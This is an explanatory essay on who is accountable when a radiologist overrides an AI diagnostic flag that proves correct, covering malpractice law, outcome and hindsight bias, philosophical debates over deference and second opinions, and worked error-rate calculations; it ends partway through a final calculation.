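# Accountability when a human expert overrides an AI system that was right

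## When an expert overrules an AI that was right

Hospitals, courts and carmakers use AI systems that recommend a diagnosis, a bail decision or a manoeuvre and let a person make the final choice. The person overrides the system when they receive its recommendation and decide to act against it. Sometimes an override ends in harm and the AI turns out to have been right. People then want to know why the expert rejected the advice, whether the expert was at fault, and who should pay. Different bodies answer these questions under different rules, and answering one does not settle the others.

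In a hypothetical case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that could mean a stroke. The physician is considering t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but can worsen bleeding in the brain, and first orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist knows about the flag but reports no evidence of bleeding. After the patient gets the drug, the bleed worsens and causes irreversible brain damage. The patient sues the radiologist.

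Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues wrote this hypothetical case for an experiment with mock jurors, research participants who read about a case and judge it as a juror would. They report the experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the clinical details. Real cases are hard to find because most malpractice claims settle out of public view and the rest take years, as the researchers explain in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. An invented case also lets its writers stipulate that the bleed was there and that the software had found it, which is rarely certain at the start of a real dispute.

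### The four combinations

An expert can accept or reject advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. For a scan that the AI has flagged, the results look like this:

| | The flag was right | The flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The radiologist accepts it** | The report mentions the bleed and the physician withholds t-PA | The report mentions a bleed that is not there, and a patient who might have benefited goes without the drug |
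| **The radiologist rejects it** | The bleed goes unreported and the drug makes it worse | The false alarm goes no further and the patient gets the drug |

This section covers the lower left cell, where the expert rejects advice that was right. It is hard to discuss without the cell beside it, where the advice was wrong, because the expert does the same thing in both. In either case, a radiologist has looked at a flagged scan and concluded that there is no bleed. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch the software's mistakes has to let them reject flags, and some of the flags they reject will be correct.

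A radiologist's report can contradict a flag even if the radiologist never considered the flag. The alert may have reached the screen after the report went out, or appeared in a window that nobody had open. Then there was no override, since the radiologist never received the recommendation, and the first questions are for whoever set up the display. Or the radiologist may have dismissed the alert out of habit after dozens of false alarms. That is formally an override, but the radiologist made it without thinking about this patient. In a considered override, the radiologist goes back to the images, looks for what might have triggered the flag and decides that it is, say, a calcium deposit and not blood.

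Radiologists already make a similar distinction among their own errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) separates perceptual errors, in which the radiologist doesn't notice a visible abnormality, from cognitive errors, in which the radiologist notices it but misjudges what it means. Perceptual errors make up 60–80% of the total. An alert should change that proportion because it is meant to make the radiologist look again, but a radiologist can search a flagged scan in good faith and still see nothing.

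Afterwards it may be impossible to tell which of these things happened. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a review of pressures on the profession, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. Such a record proves that the software flagged something, but not that the radiologist opened the flag or thought about it. Unless the radiologist wrote down a reason, a considered override and a careless click can leave the same entries in the file.

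### Who must explain, and to whom

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European public institutions. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor, who owes the explanation, and a forum, which receives it. The forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional body. The actor's duty can be formal or informal. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow, and the forum may approve of what the actor did. Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition, so a hospital that stores every AI flag but never asks a radiologist about one lacks accountability.

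A person can owe an explanation without being at fault. Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault for a harm, and it comes, if at all, after the explanation. A radiologist who looked again carefully and misread an ambiguous patch still has to account for the report, but a reasonable forum may decide that the account is good enough.

The doctor will probably have to answer to more than one forum, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The hospital may mainly want to learn whether its alerts work. A disciplinary tribunal assesses how far the doctor's own performance met professional standards, and a civil court decides whether the patient gets compensation. The same explanation can therefore satisfy some of these forums but not others.

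Forums have the opposite difficulty, called the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Four parties matter in the scan case. The expert is the radiologist. The maker is the company that designs or sells the software, and it chose how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it. The deployer is the hospital, which put the software to use and decided whether radiologists see its result before or after forming their own view. The person harmed is the patient, who had no say in these decisions. The AI system does not count as a party because Bovens's actors are people and organisations.

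Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold responsible the organisation, its head, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their part. He considers the individual approach morally the most adequate, and medical tribunals follow it. After an override, however, a tribunal that examines only the doctor's performance will not consider the threshold the maker set or the hospital's display settings. Radiologists disagree about how to divide responsibility. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for an adverse outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

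### Fault, causation and liability

Liability is a legal finding that someone must answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation. In a US malpractice suit, the patient must show that the physician owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the patient an injury. According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023), the jury needs only to find negligence more likely than not, a probability above 50%.

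Courts judge breach against the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful professional in the same circumstances. English courts ask whether a responsible body of similarly competent practitioners would support what the doctor did, and whether that view has a logical basis. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law influence judges, revised its definition of the standard in 2024. The new text defines reasonable care by the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent, and it lets juries reject a customary practice that has fallen behind. Many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now, according to the article summarised in ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025).

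None of these versions requires the doctor to be right. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court's ruling that a radiologist can examine an x-ray with proper care and still miss something the average radiologist would have found. The quoted passage doesn't cover a radiologist whom an alert had prompted to look again.

Causation has two parts in American law. The "but for" test requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and foreseeability requires that a careful physician could have anticipated harm of that sort. The "but for" test alone would include harms that a careful physician could not have anticipated. Attaluri and colleagues give the example of a patient who has a rare, dangerous reaction to anaesthesia during a breast reduction. The reaction would not have happened without the operation, but the surgeon may have been unable to foresee it.

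Rakha, Shaaban and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, put these ideas into a sequence: discrepancy, error, breach, causation, liability. They wrote it for pathologists who diagnose from tissue samples, but it fits the scan case well. The radiologist's disagreement with the software was a discrepancy, and because there was a bleed, the radiologist's report was an error. Neither establishes a breach, which depends on how a competent radiologist would have read that scan with that flag in view. The physician ordered the scan to decide about the drug, which points to causation, but the patient was already bleeding, and some of the damage might have come anyway.

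Blame, causation and liability do not always go together. Suppose the radiologist dismissed the flag without looking, but the physician, worried by some other sign, withheld the drug and the patient recovered. The radiologist deserves blame and owes the hospital an explanation, but the report caused no harm, so there is nothing to compensate. In the original case, giving the drug passes the "but for" test just as the radiologist's report does, yet a physician who relied on a specialist's report has probably done nothing wrong. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers made no mistake. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and the American Law Institute's restatement, as The ALI Adviser's *Torts* lists its contents, treats it in a separate section from the duties that institutions owe in their own right. A payment is also weak evidence of fault, since insurers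 sometimes settle because a trial would cost more.

### Judging once the answer is known

When the radiologist signed the report, nobody knew that the AI was right. The radiologist had the images, the AI's flag and perhaps some idea of how often such flags are false. With these, one could estimate the chance that the override was a mistake. The patient's later decline showed that it was. Doctors often discover missed bleeds this way. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites a multi-centre study which found that 5.4% of patients admitted with one type of brain bleed had made an earlier emergency visit at which doctors missed it. In other fields, nobody may ever learn whether an override was a mistake. For example, a judge who jails a defendant against a recommendation to release will not find out what the defendant would have done if released.

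The overrides that come to light are a skewed sample. When a radiologist correctly rejects a false flag, the patient is treated properly and no one complains. Baron and Hershey (1988) observe in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well.

They studied outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what was known at the time. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from +3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation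 succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died, although the odds were the same. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but those seven also showed the bias.

The result came from only twenty students, but it has since been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Part of the increase may come from the design, since the students in 1988 saw both endings and many remembered their earlier answers. Among participants who said that outcomes should not matter, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

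Another of the 1988 experiments is closer to the situation of an overridden AI. Baron and Hershey described a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and took the $200. On a scale from −30 to +30, participants rated his choice 15.1 when they read that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they read that it would have won. He received $200 either way, so the ratings differed because participants knew how the rejected option would have turned out. Baron and Hershey thought such a test was impossible in medicine, where the result of the rejected option is usually unknown. A stored AI recommendation provides some of that information, because anyone reviewing the scan case can see what the radiologist turned down and work out roughly what would have followed.

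It is sometimes reasonable to take results into account. A reviewer who does not know what the radiologist saw, or how carefully the radiologist looked, can fairly treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. They also accept that there can be good reasons to punish more severely when the consequences are worse. Malpractice law makes compensation depend on harm by design, and this is not a bias unless the harm also changes the verdict on whether the radiologist was careful.

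Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. It affects how likely people think the outcome was, whereas outcome bias affects how good they think the decision was, and the two can add up. In the classic demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article), people who learned how an episode had ended judged that ending to have been more likely. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Other research over five decades has found the effect in many settings, so the failures cast more doubt on the original experiment than on the bias itself.

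A 1993 study that Brady tabulates directly measured the effect of hindsight in radiology. Reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Those who did not know about the later findings saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, compared with 75% for those who did. An expert witness in a trial over the missed bleed would also know that there was something to find.

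The AI's flag complicates this because the radiologist had it before the harm occurred, so a reviewer can fairly give it weight. But the reviewer errs by giving it more weight than it deserved that day, when it was one of many flags and some of the others were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that mock jurors in an earlier study with the same scan were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates.

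## Who owes reasons when an expert and an AI disagree

Suppose the hospital asks the radiologist why the report contradicted the software's flag. The radiologist answers that the images showed no bleed. The hospital then asks what was wrong with the software's output, and the radiologist cannot say, because the software gave no reason for flagging the scan as abnormal. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether the radiologist owes the hospital anything more. They disagree about the burden of justification, which is the duty to give reasons for a choice that would otherwise count against the person who made it.

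### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, begin with how doctors treat each other's opinions. A doctor who gives a second opinion is what philosophers call an epistemic peer of the first, an expert of equal standing who examines the same evidence with the same care. Kempt and Nagel adopt the view that peers' opinions have equal weight, so each peer should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees. The doctor in charge of the patient makes the final diagnosis and must justify going against the colleague, whether or not the colleague is right. If the colleague agrees, the doctor in charge has no reason to suspect a mistake and owes no further justification.

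Two doctors who disagree can meet their duty to give reasons by discussing the case. One points to a shadow on the scan, the other explains why it is harmless, and either someone changes their mind or they look for more evidence. An AI system cannot take part in such an exchange, because its output stays the same whatever the doctor argues. The doctor could adjust the software's settings until the output looked sensible, but then it would only repeat what the doctor already believed. So the doctor can neither confirm the AI's diagnosis nor explain what is wrong with it, yet still has to justify rejecting it.

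Some tools estimate which features of a case influenced an output. Kempt and Nagel concede that the lists of key features produced by one such tool, LIME, come close to reasons. But a colleague explaining a diagnosis also says how much each feature counted and why, whereas a doctor reading LIME's list has to supply that medical interpretation. Kempt and Nagel therefore treat the list as extra evidence, not as an independent opinion.

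Their solution is the rule of disagreement. When an AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's initial one, the physician must get a second opinion from another physician. When the two diagnoses match, no further step is needed. The hospital keeps most of the software's speed, and the doctor can argue with the person who settles the conflict.

Kempt and Nagel use an example to show why an AI cannot settle such disagreements itself. A doctor consults a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis and dies in an accident before explaining it. They think the doctor cannot simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The example shows that the doctor cannot hand over the decision, but a sensible doctor would still treat the colleague's diagnosis as a strong reason to look again. An unexplained flag from an AI can be an equally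 strong reason.

Kempt and Nagel attribute an opposing view to Braun and colleagues, that a conflicting output is only more evidence. Doctors weigh uncertain evidence all the time, so the conflict changes nothing. Kempt and Nagel answer that doctors treat a second opinion as a rival diagnosis of equal standing, and that a system meant to replace the second opinion has to provide such a diagnosis. Others compare certified AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how they work. Kempt and Nagel reply that a good record can decide a disagreement in favour of one side without resolving it, and that if doctors stopped making their own diagnoses, nobody could answer for the errors.

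In the scan case, the rule would have sent the images to another radiologist. If that radiologist had found the bleed, the physician would have withheld the drug. If the second radiologist had missed it too, the patient would have suffered the same harm, but the first could have pointed to a colleague who agreed. A bleed faint enough to escape one careful radiologist may well escape another. The hospital also may not find a second radiologist in time, because t-PA must be given within hours of a stroke. The rule also assumes that the doctor forms an opinion before looking at the output. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short statement of the proposal, Kempt and Nagel concede that a doctor could look at the output first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, and otherwise rely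 on professional ethics.

### Whether agreement settles anything

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement needs justification too. A doctor who asks for a second opinion has to explain, for example, why confidence was low and why this colleague was the right one to ask, even if the colleague gives the same answer. Two doctors can also reach the same diagnosis by different rules of thumb or by coincidence, so a matching answer may not be meaningful agreement. They find out by comparing reasons. An opaque system cannot give its reasons, whether its output matches the doctor's diagnosis or conflicts with it.

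If the burden is the same whether the physician and the AI agree or disagree, the rule of disagreement must also apply when they agree. Every patient would then need another physician's opinion, and the software would slow diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand consider this a substantial reason to reject the rule.

Their argument succeeds against the claim that a doctor whose diagnosis matches the program's output owes nobody an explanation. It is weaker against the practice of sending a second reader only the cases where the doctor and the program disagree. If a radiologist and a program disagree about whether a scan shows a bleed, one of them must be wrong. Both may also be wrong when they agree, but this is less likely than either being wrong alone if their errors are largely independent. A hospital with one spare radiologist therefore has good reason to send that person the disagreements. This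 holds only if the first radiologist read the scan before seeing the program's output, because otherwise the two answers are not independent.

Agreement between a clinician and an AI can also be dangerous. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which clinician and AI are both wrong and their agreement makes the clinician more confident. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would rely on the system when it confirmed their own view, and such reliance makes false confirmation likely.

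Under the rule of disagreement, only the radiologist who overrode a correct flag has to defend the decision. If Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement also needs reasons, a colleague who accepted the same flag without reopening the images was just as careless and was only luckier in the outcome.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreements

Some disagreements between a doctor and an AI come from an error by one of them rather than a difference of opinion. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, describe three breast cancer patients whose physician uses an AI system for a second opinion. For one patient, the physician makes a mistake, copying the wrong treatment history from the file and planning a first-time treatment, while the system correctly refers to earlier treatments. For another, the system malfunctions, misreading the images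 and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman who feels well. In both cases the remedy is to find the error and adopt the other side's answer.

With the remaining patient, the physician finds no cancer and the system reports an early stage of the disease. Neither has made an identifiable error, and the physician can see how the evidence might support the system's result. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement. For a disagreement to be meaningful, the physician must be able to understand how the suggestion came about well enough to interpret it as an assessment of the evidence. If the output is wholly unintelligible, the physician may feel that there is a disagreement but has nothing to debate.

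A physician can be wrong in a meaningful disagreement without having made a mistake in this sense, because the evidence allowed both diagnoses. When a biopsy later confirms the early cancer, that result alone does not show that the physician made a mistake. A reviewer would have to find an error like the miscopied file. But reviewers usually start from the biopsy result, which exposes them to hindsight bias.

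Kempt and colleagues worry about how working beside such a system every day affects physicians. They say the system has "shadow expertise" because it competes with the physician's judgment but cannot take responsibility when it is wrong. Some designers have proposed showing an AI's diagnosis only when its confidence exceeds the individual physician's success rate for that disease. A physician who overrode such a diagnosis would be rejecting advice that was shown because the system usually does better than they do. Physicians might then stop proposing rare diagnoses, which are more often wrong but sometimes save a patient whom everyone else has misjudged. Or they might wait for the AI's diagnosis and confirm whatever it is.

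They defend a physician's "prerogative to be wrong" against this pressure. The physician may break the tie because only the physician can take responsibility for the result. But the physician still owes reasons. In their view, rejecting a reasonable AI diagnosis without adequate reasons is as bad as ignoring a colleague's second opinion, even if the physician is willing to take full responsibility.

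The article concludes that AI can improve diagnosis without shifting the burden of justification to physicians, but the argument just described does shift it, as the article acknowledges. It tries to resolve this inconsistency by calling the burden ethical rather than epistemic, meaning that physicians owe reasons because they are responsible for patients, not because the AI is more reliable. This changes the basis of the duty, but a radiologist called before a hospital committee would still have just as much to explain.

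Kempt and colleagues also separate responsibility from blame. If two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis and only one consulted an AI, the one who did seems less blameworthy because they used every available source. If the AI agreed with the wrong diagnosis, the physician remains responsible but may deserve little blame. Kempt and colleagues do not work out the reverse case, in which the physician consulted the AI and rejected a correct answer. Consulting it was still diligent, but if physicians get some of their credit for heeding the advice, even when it is wrong, this physician can expect to get less.

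### The case for deference

Perhaps the radiologist should have followed the flag. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making*, suppose that an AI system is better than doctors at reaching correct medical verdicts. Doctors who meet their obligation to use the best available evidence will then adopt the system's verdict. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch are uneasy about this result because they think it violates central principles of patient-centred medicine, but they see no way around it on the evidence alone. They allow that hard-won know-how can sometimes "excuse" a doctor who departs from the system's recommendation, a word that puts the burden on the doctor.

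Grote and Berens (2020) argue in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* that deferring to an AI can seem reasonable even if the AI is not superior to the doctor. In their example, a dermatologist classifies a skin lesion one way and an algorithm classifies it another way with similar confidence. The algorithm's developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so deferring to it looks like deferring to a panel. But Grote and Berens also have reservations, and Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel draw on the same article for their worry that doctors will become reluctant to make independent diagnoses.

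The case for deferring to an AI system is strongest when the doctor has no information that the system lacks. If a program outperforms radiologists on exactly this kind of scan, and a radiologist can say only "I read it differently", the program's reading is more likely to be right. The case is weaker when the doctor has an older scan or has spoken to the patient. It also depends on using the right measure of performance, since a system can be accurate overall while many of its positive flags are false.

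### The case for a right to overrule

The opposite position is based on the clinician's responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* follows the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino in holding that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI systems do none of these things, so a clinician's accountability cannot pass to them. Clinicians must therefore be able to reject a recommendation, because it would be unfair to hold them accountable for decisions they had no power to change. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association also call for this power. In the cardiology interviews, several cardiologists and patients wanted clinicians to check the system's results and overrule them where necessary.

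This argument establishes who decides, but it gives no standard for deciding well. A radiologist who has the right to reject an AI system's flag can still reject it carelessly. Having that right also makes it harder for the radiologist to escape blame afterwards, because they cannot say that the software made the choice.

### A patient with a small clot

Pozzi and colleagues test deference, overruling and the second-opinion rule on a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery, called a subsegmental pulmonary embolism. Untreated acute pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is a blood thinner. But this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, and clots this small may not need treatment. The guidelines leave the choice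 to the doctor.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has used an AI system called PE-TER for more than five years, and its recommendations have been about as good as those of clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinner. Dr. Parker, who is experienced, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences with blood thinners, is worried about bleeding.

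Pozzi and colleagues object to deference because PE-TER and Dr. Parker have different information. PE-TER can compare this patient with many similar patients and their outcomes, while Dr. Parker can see how the patient looks and hear what the patient fears. Good average performance does not make PE-TER an expert whose output should displace everything Dr. Parker has learned at the bedside. They add that published claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. The objection about inflated claims will weaken wherever systems improve, but the one about missing information will hold as long as doctors can learn things from patients that never reach the software.

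They object that the guidelines grant the power to overrule without saying when to use it. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject a reliable system and still comply. They cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They know of little documentation of similar harm from medical AI and describe the subject as under-researched. Treating every disagreement as a choice between obeying and overruling also discards information. Dr. Parker, for example, might reconsider after reading PE-TER's recommendation and prescribe a short course of the drug.

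The second-opinion rule has practical problems here. Treatment has to start promptly, and finding another doctor takes time. That doctor might prefer a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving Dr. Parker with more disagreement than before. Even if the two doctors agreed, PE-TER's recommendation would remain unexplained. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also considers letting the patient decide, but finds this inadequate because patients often cannot judge between a doctor and a statistical model. The clinician, who has a duty to act in the patient's interests, remains in charge.

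Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not adopt a standard protocol for all such conflicts. Clinicians should first ask where the conflict comes from. The doctor and the system may have used different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently, or the recommendation may rest on values that the patient doesn't share. Depending on the answer, the doctor could repeat a test, adjust a dose, refer the patient elsewhere, or leave the disagreement unresolved and watch what happens. If Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree about the clot but not about the drug, the patient should hear about both the agreement and the disagreement.

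It would be hard to say that PE-TER "was right" even if Dr. Parker's patient died of the clot. The patient might have bled to death on the full dose, and one death does not show which treatment was better for similar patients. It is easier to say who was right about a missed bleed on a scan, because the bleed was either there or not. For the same reason, compromise is harder than with a drug dose, which can be reduced. The radiologist could still have reported the scan as equivocal, or telephoned the physician before anyone gave the drug.

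### What an expert can fairly be asked to explain

Rebutting a recommendation means showing where it went wrong, which nobody can do without knowing what it was based on. If experts had to rebut an AI's recommendation to justify overriding it, a radiologist who rejected an unexplained flag could never justify the decision, whatever the scan showed. Radiologists could avoid blame only by following the flags, so the hospital would in effect have a policy of deferring to the AI without having decided on one.

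But a doctor can justify an override without rebutting anything. Some reasons are about the patient. The radiologist might have found the same bright spot on a scan from two years earlier, which suggests calcium rather than fresh blood. Other reasons are about the system's reliability, such as how often its flags are false, how it performs on patients like this one, and whether its accuracy has dropped since the hospital bought a new scanner. Durán and Jongsma, whose work Pozzi and colleagues describe, call such facts reliability indicators. These indicators let a user judge whether to believe an output without looking inside the system.

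Kempt and Nagel give track records little role here, because a track record is a general argument and does not address the particular case. They have a point. If a track record were enough and nine flags in ten were false, the radiologist could dismiss all ten, including the correct one, without opening the images. But "I looked and saw no bleed" is also incomplete, since the radiologist would have said the same had there been no flag. A good justification combines the two, for example that the radiologist knew the software often marks calcium, checked the marked spot and found signs of calcium there. If a general record cannot by itself justify rejecting an output, it cannot by itself justify accepting one either, which is a problem for deferring to the AI.

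The radiologist can give reasons about the patient, but the maker and the hospital have most of the facts about the AI system's reliability. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2022), in *Responsibility beyond design*, say physicians' duties include knowing the range of reasonable outputs, watching for a decline in the system's accuracy, and noticing when their own skills fade. One radiologist sees too few bleeds to estimate an error rate from memory, while a hospital can pool the results of thousands of scans. A hospital that never did this, or never told its radiologists the results, cannot fairly criticise one of them for not knowing the error rate. When it asks what was wrong with the output, it should direct part of that question to its own managers and the maker.

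A demand for reasons also favours judgments that are easy to put into words. Experienced clinicians rely partly on what Pozzi and colleagues call tacit knowledge, or a trained gut feeling. A committee that never accepts "it didn't look like blood to me" will reject some good judgments, but always accepting it would excuse careless ones. The committee can at least check whether the radiologist went back to the marked spot, which doesn't depend on how well the radiologist can explain the decision.

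Better explanations from the software might make the exchange less one-sided, although Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can give users a false sense of justification. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose systems that prompt clinicians to justify their judgments and show how uncertain the output is and which data are missing. They want clinicians to treat a conflict as a sign of uncertainty rather than proof that someone erred. Experiments are needed to test whether requiring reasons improves decisions. It is fairer to expect clinicians to give reasons for disagreeing with a system that shows its limits than with one that only produces a flag.

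A radiologist who rejects an AI's flag owes reasons for doing so when signing the report. This duty is the same whether a bleed is later found or the flag proves false.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour when they can predict and control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully do either, so it seems unfair to blame them. The machine itself cannot bear blame, which leaves nobody to answer for the harm.

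This gap does not arise in the scan case, because the software behaved as intended and the harm followed from a report that a person wrote and could have written differently. Kempt and Nagel use the term more broadly, for the position of a doctor who can neither confirm an AI's diagnosis nor explain rejecting it. That fits the radiologist, who is still responsible for the report but cannot explain rejecting the software's finding.

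Nobody may be at fault, even though the patient was harmed. The radiologist may have looked carefully and judged reasonably, the maker may have sold a sound product, and the hospital may have trained its staff and shared the error rates. Such cases occurred in medicine long before AI, when a careful doctor reasonably disagreed with a colleague who proved to be right. If nobody did anything blameworthy, the lack of blame is not a gap in accountability, though the question of who should pay remains.

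The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, which she calls the moral crumple zone. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, in which investigators and the public focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had shaped those errors.

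Elish's term can apply even when the flag was correct and the software has no failure for the radiologist to absorb, because the flag is only part of the arrangement that was meant to protect the patient. The maker may have set the threshold so low that radiologists spent their shifts closing false alarms. The hospital may have allowed two minutes per scan, or shown the flag without marking the suspicious area. In those conditions the radiologist formally had the final decision but little chance to make it well. The maker can point out that its product found the bleed, a defence it would not have had if the software had missed it, and the hospital can point to a policy that left the decision to the doctor. The term fits a radiologist in that position, but not one who had the time, the error rates and a marked image, and closed the alert without looking.

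## How often a reasonable override turns out wrong

A doctor can have good reasons for an override and still be wrong. How often this happens depends mainly on how accurate the doctor and the AI are, and on how sure the doctor was about the case. A committee reviewing one override seldom has these numbers, but a calculation with invented figures shows what the committee should expect.

### A doctor facing a more accurate AI

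Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, correctly in 90% of cases. A doctor working alone is right in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right 90% of the time whether or not the doctor is. In 1,000 cases, the results look like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
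| **Doctor wrong** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The doctor and the AI disagree 260 times. Since the question has only two answers, one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 180 of these cases and the doctor in 80. A doctor who overrode the AI every time they disagreed would be wrong in 69% of the overrides and gain nothing from having the AI.

But 80% is an average, and doctors are surer about some scans than others. Suppose this doctor was 95% sure before seeing the AI's contrary answer, and is right in 95% of cases that feel like this one. In 1,000 such cases, the doctor is right 950 times, and the AI contradicts 95 of those correct answers. The doctor is wrong 50 times, and the AI contradicts 45 of those. The doctor is therefore right in 95 of the 140 disagreements, or 68%. The doctor should keep to the original diagnosis when the AI disagrees, but will be wrong in about one in three of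 those cases.

An override is as likely to be right as wrong when the doctor's initial confidence equals the AI's accuracy, here 90%. A doctor who was less sure than that should defer. The confidence also has to be well founded. If a doctor who feels 95% sure is right in only 85% of such cases, a contrary answer from the AI lowers the doctor's chance of being right to 39%.

Suppose the doctor is 95% sure in half of all cases and 65% sure in the other half, which gives the same 80% average. If the doctor overrides only in the confident half, the two together are right in 92.5% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone. This policy produces 70 overrides per 1,000 cases, of which 22 or 23 are wrong. Forbidding overrides would prevent those mistakes but lead to 25 more errors overall.

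### When both make the same mistakes

Errors are often correlated, because a faint bleed, for example, is hard for both a radiologist and software to detect. If the doctor is still right in 80% of 1,000 cases and the AI in 90%, but both are wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, they disagree only 180 times, and the doctor is right in 40 of these, or 22%. In the extreme case where the doctor makes every mistake the AI makes, every override is wrong.

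The change also affects confident doctors. If the AI now contradicts 5% of a doctor's correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, as these figures imply, a doctor who was 95% sure is right in 58% of disagreements instead of 68%. Agreement is also less reassuring, because an answer the doctor and the AI share is now correct 93% of the time, down from 97%.

A doctor who sees the AI's output before forming an opinion can adopt its mistakes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They also spent less time looking at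 the cancers. The Radiological Society of North America reports another experiment, in which physicians were right in 85% to 93% of cases when the AI's advice was correct and in about a quarter when it was wrong. A hospital therefore cannot predict the quality of its doctors' overrides from tests in which the doctor and the software worked separately.

### When a miss costs more than a check

The calculations so far treat all errors as equally bad, which is false for brain bleeds. Suppose half of an AI's flags are false (a false discovery rate of 50%), and the radiologist reports 90% of bleeds (sensitivity) and clears 95% of scans without one (specificity). Of 200 flagged scans, 100 show a bleed, and the radiologist misses 10 of them. The radiologist also correctly clears 95 of the other 100. Of the 105 flags the radiologist rejects, 10 were right, so a bleed is still about 9.5% likely after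 a flag and a negative reading.

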